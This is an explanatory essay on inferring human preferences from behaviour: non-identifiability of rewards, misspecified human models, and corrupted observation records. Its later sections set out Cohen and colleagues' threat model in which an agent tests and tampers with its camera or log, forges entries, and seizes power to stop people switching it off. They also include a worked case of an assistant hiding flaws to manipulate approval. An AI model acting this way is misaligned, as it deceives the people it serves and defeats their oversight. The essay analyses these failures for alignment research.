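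Opposite rewards can explain the same action without the implausible assumption that a person always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a hand that only one other hand could beat, and she calls a bet that Bob has made with great confidence. She may want to win money and believe the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. Alice is rational in both cases, and the two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. Seeing how she reached her decision might reveal which reward she has, if an observer could tell which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

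Armstrong and Mindermann show that the possible losses are large, using a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues' paper on corrupted reward channels. For any policy a learner follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss. If the planner is unrestricted, that reward function also fits the behaviour. In the drinks example, let each drink be worth between −1 and 1, so that the greatest possible loss is 2. An assistant that serves coffee with probability $q$ loses $2(1-q)$ on average if coffee is worth 1 and tea −1, and $2q$ if the values are the other way round. For any $q$, at least one of these losses is 1 or more, which is half the greatest possible loss.

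### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces the person's policy in one more step, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit pair is the policy plus an instruction to ignore rewards, so it is hardly more complicated than the policy and is among the simplest explanations.

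A program for a habit that covers every situation can be short, because it can use a rule such as "make the drink you like" internally and output the resulting habit, instead of storing an enormous list of actions. The rule alone is therefore not much shorter than the program for the habit.

The pair of planner and reward that most people would accept as correct probably needs a longer program. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include the strength of that effect and of many other biases. Someone also has to decide which behaviour counts as a mistake and which as a preference. These judgements differ between cultures, and sometimes the same person's judgement changes from one conversation to the next.

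Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but label it a conjecture, not a proof. They do prove that a pair and its reverse are about equally complex in any programming language where changing a sign takes little code. This result alone means that simplicity can't determine which drink to serve, because the correct pair and its reverse recommend opposite drinks. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not help. Requiring only the reward or only the planner to be simple does not help either, since zero is the simplest reward and "take whatever scores highest now" is a very simple planner.

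People still regularly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data. One might be that adults usually pick what they prefer when the options are familiar and in plain view. That would rule out the perverse coffee drinker and make the pure habit explanation unlikely.

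De Peuter and Kaski, in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, a paper from 2023, describe an assistant that works along these lines. It gives advice on tasks such as planning a day trip, and infers the person's reward and biases together from how they respond. If the person has action $a$ in mind and the assistant suggests $a'$, the probability that they switch is

$$P(a \to a') = \frac{e^{\beta\left[Q(a') - Q(a)\right]}}{1 + e^{\beta\left[Q(a') - Q(a)\right]}}$$

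where $Q$ is what the person thinks each action is worth, which may be wrong, and $\beta$ is positive. A person who prefers worse options is therefore not among the candidates. In simulations, this assistant did better than one that ignored biases. The simulated people did behave as the model assumed, however, and real ones may not.

### Three ways to learn the wrong lesson

In the original assistance game, the assistant assumes that the person always acts optimally. If it keeps this assumption when it knows the person doesn't, it can infer the wrong reward function even though the correct one is among its candidates. It can also draw conclusions when none of its candidates is correct.

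A person might have circular preferences. Offered two breakfasts at a time, they choose eggs over porridge, porridge over toast, and toast over eggs. Offered all three, they choose eggs, porridge and toast in the proportions 1:2:3. The assistant considers two reward functions equally likely. Eggs are worth 0 under both. Porridge is worth 10 and toast 5 under the first, while porridge is worth 5 and toast 10 under the second. Offering all three breakfasts subtracts 1 from the reward.

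The assistant expects the person to take the best breakfast on offer, so offering porridge and toast is worth 10, offering all three is worth 9, and either pair that includes eggs is worth 7.5 on average. It offers porridge and toast, and the person takes porridge. Even if the assistant allows for mistakes, with $\alpha = 1$, this one choice moves it from even odds to about 148 to 1 in favour of the first reward function. Had it offered all three, the person would have chosen toast most often, and the evidence would on average have favoured the second. The assistant also never sees the person choose eggs over porridge, which would have counted against both of its hypotheses. What it learns depends on the menu, which it chose by assuming that the person's preferences were consistent.

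In the second example, a person wants to solve a puzzle but can't do it without a hint. Suppose that solving it has a reward of 10 for someone who wants to and 0 for someone who doesn't, that both are equally likely, and that giving a hint reduces the reward by 1. The assistant assumes the person plays optimally, so that if they wanted the solution they would write it down without help. It therefore calculates that a hint would gain nothing, and gives none. When the person gives up, it concludes they never wanted to solve the puzzle. An assistant that took account of the person's actual abilities would value the hint at $0.5 \times 10 - 1 = 4$ and give it.

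In the third, more worrying example, an assistant builds a house, and the person then approves it or has it torn down. If the assistant builds honestly, the house is flawless 80% of the time. The assistant can instead build manipulatively, hiding any flaws. Any rejected house is worth 0, and an approved house built honestly is worth 10. The assistant does not know whether the person objects to manipulation or welcomes it. An approved house built manipulatively is worth −100 if they object and 11 if they welcome it.

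Let $q$ be the probability that manipulation is welcome. Building honestly is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. The assistant expects a person who objects to reject any manipulative house, which would give 0, so building one is worth $11q$. In a single round, manipulation is the better choice only if

$$11q > 8, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{8}{11} \approx 0.73$$

An assistant that starts at even odds would therefore build a single house honestly. This can change when it has more houses to build, because the person's reaction to a manipulative house seems to reveal what they want. With $q = 0.5$ and three houses to build, building all of them honestly is worth 24. Trying manipulation once and then doing whatever turned out to be best is worth $5.5 + 2 \times (0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times 8) = 24.5$.

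A real person cannot see the hidden flaws, so they approve the house. The assistant assumes the person plays optimally, which would mean that someone who objected to manipulation would never have approved, so it becomes certain that manipulation is welcome. If the person does object, every later house is a loss of 100 for them, but the assistant counts it as a gain of 11. An assistant that allowed for what the person could see would expect approval whether or not they objected, and would leave $q$ at 0.5.

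The forum post *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* gives a more everyday version of the problem. An assistant asks a person what they really want. The person says money, and says yes when asked if they are sure. If the assistant assumes that people know their own reward function, it has no reason to ask further. If it assumed that people have only partial and simplified ideas of what they want, it would go on to ask how they would feel about having a lot of money and nothing to spend it on.

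### Errors in ordinary data

The mistakes can be more ordinary than circular preferences or concealed flaws. Steinhardt and Evans describe how inferring values from behaviour can go wrong when the learner misjudges what a person can do, what they know or what they are planning. If the house has run out of coffee and the assistant doesn't realise, ten mornings of tea will reduce its probability that the person prefers coffee from 0.5 to about 0.00005. More data makes this error worse, which distinguishes misspecification from ordinary uncertainty. Steinhardt and Evans's own example about knowledge is someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew this will infer that they wanted a walk.

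Another simulation modelled procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. A rational person would do it at once or never. One explanation for Alice's behaviour is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. Suppose that anything $d$ days away feels $1/(1+d)$ times as large, that doing the work has a utility of $-1$, and that finishing brings a reward of 2.4 the next day. Working today then feels worth $-1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2$, but working tomorrow feels worth $-1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3$. Alice therefore puts the work off each day until the last, when she can no longer delay it.

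Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners. One assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it was very confident that finishing the work was worth less to her than the effort it required. When she finished on the last day, it attributed the whole sequence to noise and returned roughly to its initial beliefs. The other learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

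A learner can predict behaviour accurately and still infer the wrong reward. If someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100, a learner that models them as enjoying boring tasks will predict 99% of their days correctly. A learner that models the goal could reach 100%, but small errors in how it models the plan could bring it below 99%, and the wrong explanation would then predict better. Steinhardt and Evans concede that closer observation might help, since people who study for an exam probably behave differently from people who study for fun. They are wary of relying on this because, in language modelling, simpler models had often predicted text better than models with a more plausible structure.

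### How wrong a human model can be

No human model will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can still infer the right best actions when that assumption is wrong. Given unlimited data, it does so as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every state, even if their mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann pattern. The assumption that people are always optimal tolerates no error at all. The Boltzmann guarantee doesn't cover Alice, because she does the wrong thing on eight days out of nine.

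With the Boltzmann model, the inferred ranking of all policies, and not only the choice of the best one, is robust to a wrong value of $\alpha$ but to no other error in the model. A wrong $\alpha$ multiplies every inferred reward by the same factor, which doesn't change the ranking. The wrong scale could still mislead the household assistant when it weighs the value of the right drink against a drawback whose size it knows from elsewhere, such as the bother of being asked a question.

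These results assume that the learner knows the person's discount factor and how the world responds to actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that nearly correct values for these do not guarantee nearly correct results, contrary to what Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the method cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the learned and true reward functions, which is about the distance between two unrelated ones. The same is true of errors about how the world works.

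An example close to theirs shows how this can happen. A person can stay in, which is worth 1, or go out, which brings 90 tonight and −98.4 tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.90, going out is worth $90 - 0.90 \times 98.4 = 1.44$, so it is better than staying in. A person whose discount factor is 0.91 stays in, because going out is then worth only 0.46. An optimal-choice learner that assumes 0.90 will reject this person's true reward function as impossible. The error in the discount factor is tiny, but it changes which option is better because the two large rewards from going out almost cancel.

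The theorems describe the worst case, and how often real preferences resemble it is a separate question. Skalse and Abate note that it may be possible to avoid the worst case by restricting the candidate reward functions, provided that the true one stays among them. They also show that arbitrarily small changes in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. The simplest example is someone who is almost indifferent. With $\alpha = 1$, a person who values coffee 0.01 above tea makes coffee on 50.25% of mornings, and a person with the opposite preference makes it on 49.75%. Skalse and Abate's distance measure counts these two people as complete opposites, although getting the wrong drink would lower either person's reward by only 0.01.

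Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too can construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors. But under further assumptions, they prove that the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so better models would reliably give better inferences. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, that a single reward function fits best, fails in most real cases, and that the paper leaves open whether another normally holds. They also object to the measure of error, which compares rewards number by number and can rate two reward functions as close even when they rank policies in opposite orders. These objections seem fair, but they don't settle what happens in typical cases.

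Experiments suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people with various biases and compared a learner that knew the type of bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming the wrong model hurt inference far more than the biases themselves did, and some biases even made the reward easier to infer. One simulated person could see at most four steps ahead and went to a nearby reward, unaware of a better one further away. The Boltzmann learner inferred that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the distant one.

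More recent work tries to assume less. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a program to go directly from behaviour to reward, without a formula for how people choose, and allows the behaviour to be suboptimal in any way. The normative assumptions come from the training examples, for which somebody has to supply the correct rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that a person's way of choosing stays the same over time, and infers the reward of someone who is still learning what to do. Unlike some earlier work, it does not require the learner to be noisily optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to both approaches, since each needs some assumption that connects behaviour to reward, but a weaker assumption is more likely to be true.

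## Whether the evidence refers to the world or to itself

A person's behaviour in an ordinary kitchen fits a reward function that gives points for the log entry "made coffee" and none for the coffee. A person would dismiss this function at once, but a machine might not. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a capable agent will take such hypotheses seriously. They conclude that it can never separate a message about its goal from the thing in the world that the message refers to. They develop the argument mainly for agents that receive rewards, where it is easiest to follow.

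### A box and a camera

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen begins with a magic box. Its screen shows a number between 0 and 1 that is always correct and represents how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. An engineer points a camera at the screen, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent doesn't initially know how its actions affect the world, so it has to learn which ones raise the number.

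An agent's misbehaviour is usually blamed on a badly chosen score, and the boat that circled in a lagoon instead of racing did have one. Cohen dislikes the common term for such cases, "specification gaming", because it suggests that more careful thought about the score would have prevented them. The box rules out a bad score as the explanation, because nobody could improve on its number, but that number still has to get from the screen to the agent through physical equipment. Cohen has seen no convincing way to avoid this problem by turning an instruction such as "make the world better" into a rule for choosing actions, though he does not claim that it is impossible.

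After a while the agent has a long record of rewards, and at least two hypotheses explain it. Under the distal hypothesis (distal means far from the agent's own computation), the reward equals the number on the box. Under the proximal hypothesis (proximal means close to that computation), it equals the number the camera records. Other hypotheses equate the reward with the number at some other point along the same chain, such as the wire from the program that reads the digits.

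Call the two hypotheses $H_P$ (proximal) and $H_D$ (distal), and the record of rewards $D$. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them:

$$\frac{P(H_P \mid D)}{P(H_D \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_P)}{P(H_D)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_P)}{P(D \mid H_D)}$$

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the record is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. An agent that starts by giving the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, still has the same odds after a million rewards.

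The agent can distinguish the two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper and not the box. Suppose the agent allows for glitches and gives this result a probability of 0.99 under the proximal hypothesis and 0.01 under the distal one. Each such result multiplies the odds in favour of the proximal hypothesis by 99. If the odds start at 99 to 1 against it, one test makes them even and a second makes them 99 to 1 in its favour.

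This was predictable from the equipment, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera. A similar trick at the wire would refute the camera hypothesis in favour of the wire hypothesis. The last hypothesis in the chain is that what counts is the arrival of the reward itself. The agent never receives a reward that did not arrive, so, as Cohen and colleagues write, "no observation can refute that".

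### Six assumptions

Whether a real agent would run the test, and what it would do afterwards, depends on six assumptions. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen's example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well, it has to spend the first few rounds of each game working out what earns points. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* quotes him as reasoning that a very advanced agent should think of the camera because people can. The assumption does not hold for a system built for a single narrow task, which may do well from habits fixed in training without working out what it is supposed to achieve.

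The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, and he takes it as evidence that such agents could be safe. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan this way unless someone makes a special effort to prevent it.

The third is that the distal hypothesis is not far more plausible than the proximal one from the start. This does not hold for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that includes planet Earth, a computer that simulates the game, and some way of interfering with that computer. A rational chess program would not use a single move to find out which hypothesis is right, and it is hard to see what move could reveal this.

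The fourth assumption is that the agent loses little by experimenting. Cohen thinks this is very likely, because a brilliant agent can usually come up with an experiment that sacrifices little. The assumption fails if the agent has few actions to choose from, or if it cares only about the near future, so that an experiment uses up much of the time that matters to it.

An example shows how these assumptions work together. Suppose that honest work keeps the box at 0.9, and that under the proximal hypothesis the agent could hold the camera's reading at 1. Tampering would then bring an extra 0.1 per step. The agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1%, and a conclusive test would cost 5 units of reward in lost work. With $p$ for the probability, $g$ for the gain per step, $n$ for the number of steps and $c$ for the cost, the test is worth running if

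$$p \times g \times n > c$$

Over 10,000 steps the left side is $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 10$, so testing leaves the agent 5 better off on average. Over 1,000 steps the left side is only 1, and testing would leave it 4 worse off. The agent breaks even at 5,000 steps. If it discounts the future instead of stopping at a fixed time, testing is worthwhile only with a discount factor above 0.9998. With a factor of 0.9, the expected gain is 0.01, far less than the 5 the agent gives up by testing.

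The break-even point depends just as much on how much reward the test sacrifices and how probable the agent considers the proximal hypothesis. If the agent finds a test that sacrifices only 0.05 in reward, it breaks even after 50 steps. If it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of one in a billion, it needs 50 billion steps to break even on the original test. A low probability is therefore little protection against a patient agent that can run a test with little loss of reward, although an extremely low one might be enough.

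The two remaining assumptions concern what happens after the test. An agent that has settled on the proximal hypothesis tries to keep the camera seeing a 1 for as long as possible, and it can always make that slightly more certain. In a short account that The Decoder republished in 2022, Cohen and Hutter imagine the agent using energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" until no energy is left for people. The Oxford page compares the agent to a heroin addict whose ability to plan is unimpaired.

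This requires a fifth assumption, that the agent has some way of gaining that much power. The assumption would be false if engineers had isolated the agent from the outside world. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win. That seems reasonable when the gap in ability is very large, but it might not hold if the agent were only slightly more capable than the people trying to stop it.

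People could also use other machines to guard the equipment. Cohen doubts this would work, because a guard that also wanted to control its own reward would accept an offer of maximum reward forever in return for not interfering. But his argument assumes that the guards have the same flaw. A guard that satisfied none of the first four assumptions, or that cared only about the next hour, would have no obvious reason to accept the offer.

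The interviewer, Fin, asks why the agent would go to such trouble when it could simply change the number in its own memory. Cohen answers that people would notice and switch it off, so it would also have to secure its position. He doubts that a somewhat weaker agent would cause a smaller disaster, because if it could not win, behaving badly would only get it switched off. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he puts a probability on each of the assumptions.

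A household assistant could fail the person who relies on it without meeting the last two conditions. If nobody reads the log, the assistant can write in it without having to overcome anyone's opposition.

### Actions in place of rewards

On the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Cohen* page, Cohen applies the conclusion to any physical system meant to give the agent observations that it treats as evidence about its goal. The household log is such a system. Cohen and colleagues' 2022 paper also discusses "an analogous failure mode of approximate solutions to assistance games".

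The interview describes how the problem arises when an agent learns from behaviour. The agent looks at a record of human actions and tries to infer which of their consequences the person was aiming for. Its designers hope it will conclude that the person chose the actions to bring about good results, which is the distal hypothesis in this case. But the actions also reliably had the consequence of getting "human-like actions entered" into the machine that runs the agent. If the agent took this to be their purpose, it would seize the machine and make sure that such entries kept coming.

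In the household example, $R_C$ made coffee worth 2 and tea worth 1. Let $R_L$ assign 2 to the log entry "made coffee" and 1 to the entry "made tea". While the camera and the software work properly, making either drink also produces its entry, so a Boltzmann-rational person with $\alpha = 1$ makes coffee with probability 0.73 under either reward function. Neither choice changes the odds between $R_C$ and $R_L$, because the likelihood ratio is $0.73/0.73$ for coffee and $0.27/0.27$ for tea. The assistant can learn from the log that the person prefers coffee to tea, but not whether the preference is for the drinks or for the entries.

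A vaguer proximal hypothesis would fit the behaviour less well. If the person wanted human-like entries of any kind, tea would serve as well as coffee, and each would have a probability of 0.5. Ten coffees in a row would be about 45 times as likely under $R_C$ as under this hypothesis. To fit as well as the distal hypothesis, the proximal one has to match the person's preferences in detail. It can do this with little added complexity by copying $R_C$ and replacing each drink with its log entry.

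Cohen raised a related problem before the 2022 paper, in a short note called *IRL in General Environments*. Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, like the original assistance game, typically take the list of human actions as given. A machine in the real world would have to extract this list from raw data, together with the actions the person could have taken instead. In the discussion that followed the note, Cohen said he did not think he had seen anyone warn that the difficulty of recognising human actions might jeopardise the whole approach.

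Recognition also makes the proximal hypothesis possible. The original game has no log, so a log entry can't be the goal. Once software has to recognise the action, "the person made coffee" and "the software reported that the person made coffee" are different events, and the person could want either.

### What a test could reveal without a reward

The next step, and the least developed part of the argument, would be for the assistant to test the two hypotheses, as the reward learner did with its piece of paper. Cohen says in the interview that the agent has a similar incentive to test but that the test "looks slightly different", though the difference may be more than slight.

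Suppose the assistant itself writes "made coffee" in the log. The reward learner received an informative number when it covered the camera, but the assistant sees only the entry it has just written. Both hypotheses predicted that entry, so seeing it doesn't change their odds, and the assistant has no way to see whether the entry was worth anything.

The test with the paper was also conclusive only because the distal hypothesis held that the reward received always equals the number on the box, so a single mismatch refuted it. In Russell's account of assistance games, the signal is a report about the goal and can be wrong. An agent that thought of its signal this way would expect to receive the number on the paper, attribute the mismatch to the paper, and go on caring about the box. The experiment would refute neither hypothesis for this agent, and which one it acted on would depend on its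 prior.

An informative test would have to involve the person. Suppose the assistant fills in tomorrow's entry tonight and the person knows about it. If the person makes coffee only for the sake of the entry, they no longer have a reason to prefer it, and they make coffee or tea with a probability of 0.5 each. If they want the drink itself, the probability of coffee is still 0.73. Ten mornings of coffee in a row would favour the distal hypothesis by about 45 to 1. Behaviour can therefore provide evidence against a proximal hypothesis, which no experiment with the reward alone could do.

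The test is informative only if the person knows that the entry is already there. Otherwise, both hypotheses predict that they will behave as usual. Even when the person knows, the test does not rule out another proximal hypothesis, that they want entries caused by their own movements. Forged entries would not satisfy this goal, but an assistant that adopted it might try to keep the person making coffee in front of the camera all day.

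By Ramachandran and Amir's rule, an assistant that cannot tell which reward function is correct should average the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. If $R_L$ has a probability of 1% and $R_C$ has 99%, serving a coffee is worth $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$ and forging an entry is worth $0.01 \times 2 = 0.02$. If only one entry counts each morning, the assistant should serve the coffee, and also forge the entry if doing so loses less than 0.02 of reward elsewhere. If every entry counts, a program that forges 1,000 entries each morning is worth 20, about ten times as much as the coffee.

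So the assistant might tamper with the log without testing anything first. A low probability for the proximal hypothesis protects the person only if the reward the entries could bring is limited.

### Making the proximal hypothesis implausible

The chess program suggests giving the agent a prior that assigns almost no probability to the proximal hypothesis. This is harder for an agent that works in the real world because, as Cohen points out, its job may require it to understand cameras and computers anyway. Its model then needs only a small addition to make the reward depend on what the camera sees.

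Cohen grants that the remedy is a bit more plausible when the evidence is behaviour. He doesn't explain why, but one reason might be that people made coffee long before anything logged it. An assistant that knew this could reasonably doubt that people make coffee for the sake of the log. A reward signal has no such history, because people set it up purely so that the agent would receive it.

Assistance games weaken this reasoning a little. A person who teaches the assistant, as in the game with paperclips and staples, is acting partly to put something in the record. They do this to influence what the assistant does later, but the assistant has to infer that purpose. The hypothesis that people act in order to be recorded is therefore less far-fetched in an assistance game than in an ordinary kitchen.

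Luca, the other interviewer, proposes training the agent on labelled counterexamples. An engineer would put a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times and tell the agent that these rewards do not count. Cohen replies that the label has to reach the agent too, for instance through a button the engineer presses. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "the reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button", which fits all the examples, including the labelled ones. The household equivalent would be "entries are good unless somebody has marked them as fake".

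The new hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the old one, and Cohen thinks this may be worth exploring. An agent that prefers simple explanations might halve the probability of a hypothesis for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. Twenty extra bits would reduce a probability of 1% to about one in a hundred million, and the test that lost the agent 5 would then take about five billion steps to make up the loss. But a thousand labelled sheets of paper would not add a thousand times as many bits as one, because once the hypothesis includes the exception for the button, it fits further examples of the same kind without any extra bits. To add more bits, the engineer would have to keep inventing new kinds of exception, and Cohen leaves open whether that is practical.

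### Whether trained systems seek reward

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes the premise that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward at all. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimiser would choose the reward without the pizza. Turner claims that training does not necessarily produce such an agent. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the discussion to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly and do not plan with a model of the world.

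REINFORCE, one of the simplest of these methods, shows what Turner has in mind. After the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, the method changes the network's parameters $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, G\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

where $G$ is the total reward that followed and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely. A total of 2 pushes the parameters twice as far in that direction as a total of 1, and a total of 0 leaves them alone. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward or to care about it. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner accordingly describes reward as a tool that controls the strength of the updates, and dismisses as "nonsense" a passage in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that treats wireheading as an inherent tendency of reinforcement learning.

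Fin puts the objection to Cohen with an analogy. A breeder who keeps choosing the most obedient puppy from each litter will end up with obedient dogs, even if none of them ever wanted a treat.

Cohen makes two replies. The first returns to the series of unfamiliar video games. An agent that does well at all of them must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. The agent could interfere with that observation, whatever it is, and Cohen's argument only requires "reward" to mean an observation of this kind. The second reply is that an agent is unlikely to collect far more reward than any person could unless it is trying to.

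Cohen also thinks part of the dispute is about wording. Some people would say that a chess program wants to win, while he would say that it believes reward comes only from winning. Both descriptions fit the same program, but Cohen prefers the second because it draws attention to the enormous built-in bias the program must have towards that one explanation of reward.

The first reply shows that a flexible agent needs evidence about its goal, but not that it would come to value the evidence. Someone who enjoys video games reads the score to find out what counts, but would get no pleasure from editing it. Cohen could answer that this person has the kind of built-in bias he is talking about. The disagreement is then about whether training tends to produce such a bias, which neither argument establishes.

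Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet it seems to have left people with habits that no longer serve that end, since most do not try to have as many descendants as they can. Cohen responds that evolution is slow and is shaped only by what actually happens. Sperm banks have not existed long enough for people to have adapted to them. A training program with a model of the world could generate imaginary cases, including ones in which an old habit no longer helps, and correct the system before it met them. This is a reason to expect future training to remove such habits more thoroughly than evolution has, though it is little reason to expect the same of systems trained without such a model.

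Turner's objection matters less for the assistant in an assistance game, because that assistant has a goal by design and doesn't need to acquire one through training. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft program, also seems to fall outside the methods Turner discusses, because it searches ahead and predicts rewards. An assistant in an assistance game acts on whichever hypotheses its designers or its prior allow, so if one of them is proximal, the assistant will give that hypothesis some weight.

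### Whether idealised agents are a guide to real ones

The 2022 paper analyses a formal, idealised agent, an approach Rohin Shah had already questioned in the discussion of Cohen's earlier note. Cohen had tested inverse reinforcement learning by imagining an agent like AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment. Shah did not think this was the right test, because such an agent seemed doomed to be misaligned and the systems people actually build would look nothing like it.

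Cohen answered with three propositions. First, an agent can achieve its goals only to the extent that its model of the world is accurate, though the model need only be about as accurate as a typical person's. Second, a Bayesian agent with a large enough set of hypotheses arrives at an accurate model, so any competent agent's model must end up close to the Bayesian one. Third, it follows that if the Bayesian version of a design is unsafe, a real version will be either incompetent or unsafe. Cohen allows for an exception if, for some particular reason, a small error in prediction would make the agent much less inclined towards dangerous plans.

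Shah replied that dividing an agent into goals, a model of the world and a planning method was the wrong way to analyse it. Cohen then asked about designs that do divide agents in this way, as inverse reinforcement learning does. Shah thought the reasoning was plausibly right for those designs and saw nothing obviously wrong with it, but he stressed that it was hard to judge intuitions he did not share. The two therefore disagreed little about the designs that matter most for assistance games.

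The third proposition still has a gap when applied to the log. The distal and proximal hypotheses fit everything the assistant has observed equally well, so an accurate model of the world does not determine how much weight each gets. Two agents could predict equally well even if one gave the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1% and the other gave it one in a billion. In the box example, the first would find a test worthwhile after 5,000 steps and the second only after 50 billion. The idealised agent's behaviour is a good guide to a real agent's only if the two start with similar priors about their goals.

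A reward learner's prior might not matter for long. The learner would not need to run the test deliberately, because a sheet of paper that fell in front of the camera by accident would provide the same evidence. An assistant that sees only actions would learn much less from such an accident, so its prior could continue to determine its behaviour for as long as it runs.

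## How a corrupted record of behaviour misleads the learner

An assistant with the right goal and an accurate model of human behaviour can still learn the opposite of what a person wants if its log of their behaviour is wrong. Suppose the person prefers coffee and makes it on 73% of mornings, as a Boltzmann-rational person with $\alpha = 1$ would. The recognition software mistakes 60% of these coffees for tea but never mistakes tea for coffee. After 100 mornings, the log contains about 29 coffees and 71 teas. Each entry shifts the odds by a factor of about 2.7, so an assistant that trusts the log ends up favouring tea by more than a billion billion to one.

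An assistant that knew the software's error rate could infer the person's preference from the same log. It would expect about 29 coffee entries from someone who prefers coffee and only 11 from someone who prefers tea, so it would favour coffee by about 270,000 to one. But it may not know the error rate. If the software recorded 63% of coffees as tea, a person who prefers coffee would leave the same kind of log as a person who prefers tea and has error-free software, so the assistant could not tell the two cases apart however many mornings it observed.

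### A light switch and a camera that fails in the dark

The assistant may not catch the error even if it compares the log with what happens in the kitchen afterwards. Everitt and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, give an example where this check fails, an assistance game with two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, which can stand for a brightly lit kitchen and a dimly lit one. At each step the assistant can make the lights bright ($a_1$), make them dim ($a_2$), or wait ($w$) and leave the choice to the person. The person has two buttons, "brighten" ($a^H_1$) and "dim" ($a^H_2$), which work only when the assistant waits and the kitchen is already dim.

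Even then the buttons are unreliable, and the assistant does not know how unreliable. In the version that Everitt and colleagues published at a conference, the chances depend on an unknown number $p$:

| In a dim kitchen, the person presses | Lights turn bright | Lights stay dim |
|---|---|---|
| "brighten" | $1 - p$ | $p$ |
| "dim" | $0.5 - p$ | $0.5 + p$ |

The person wants a bright kitchen, so they press "brighten" whenever it is dim. The camera works well in bright light, but in dim light the software always records "pressed dim" instead. The true value of $p$ is 0.5, so the lights come on after half of the presses.

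The assistant therefore has a log full of "pressed dim" entries, but it sees the kitchen turn bright half the time. Two hypotheses explain this. Under $H_1$, which is true, the person wants bright light, the log is wrong in the dark, and $p$ is 0.5, so "brighten" works half the time. Under $H_2$, the person wants dim light, the log is right, and $p$ is 0, so "dim" fails half the time. Both hypotheses predict the same entries and the same lighting, so no evidence can change the odds between them.

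If the assistant knew that $p$ was 0.5, it would catch the error the first time the lights came on, because a real press of "dim" could never have that result. It misses the error because it is uncertain about the buttons. Watching the person in a bright kitchen doesn't help. The buttons do nothing there, so people who like bright light and people who like dim light have no reason to press different ones, and all the evidence about the person's preference comes from the one state in which the log is wrong.

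The assistant's choice therefore depends on its prior. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent considers equipment more likely to be working than faulty, which is usually sensible. Suppose the assistant gives $H_2$ a probability of 0.9, and the lighting the person prefers is worth 1 per step and the other lighting 0. Keeping the kitchen dim then seems to be worth 0.9 per step but is actually worth 0, so the assistant's regret is as large as possible. The assistant also has no reason to wait for the person to use the buttons again, since it expects to learn nothing from them.

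Readers of an early version of this example objected that only the assistant can turn a bright kitchen dim. If the person had the same options, the mistaken belief might never matter. Everitt replied that the lights could just as well go dim by chance. The example needs only an assistant that can keep the kitchen dim and a person whose behaviour in a bright kitchen gives no evidence of how they feel about a dim one.

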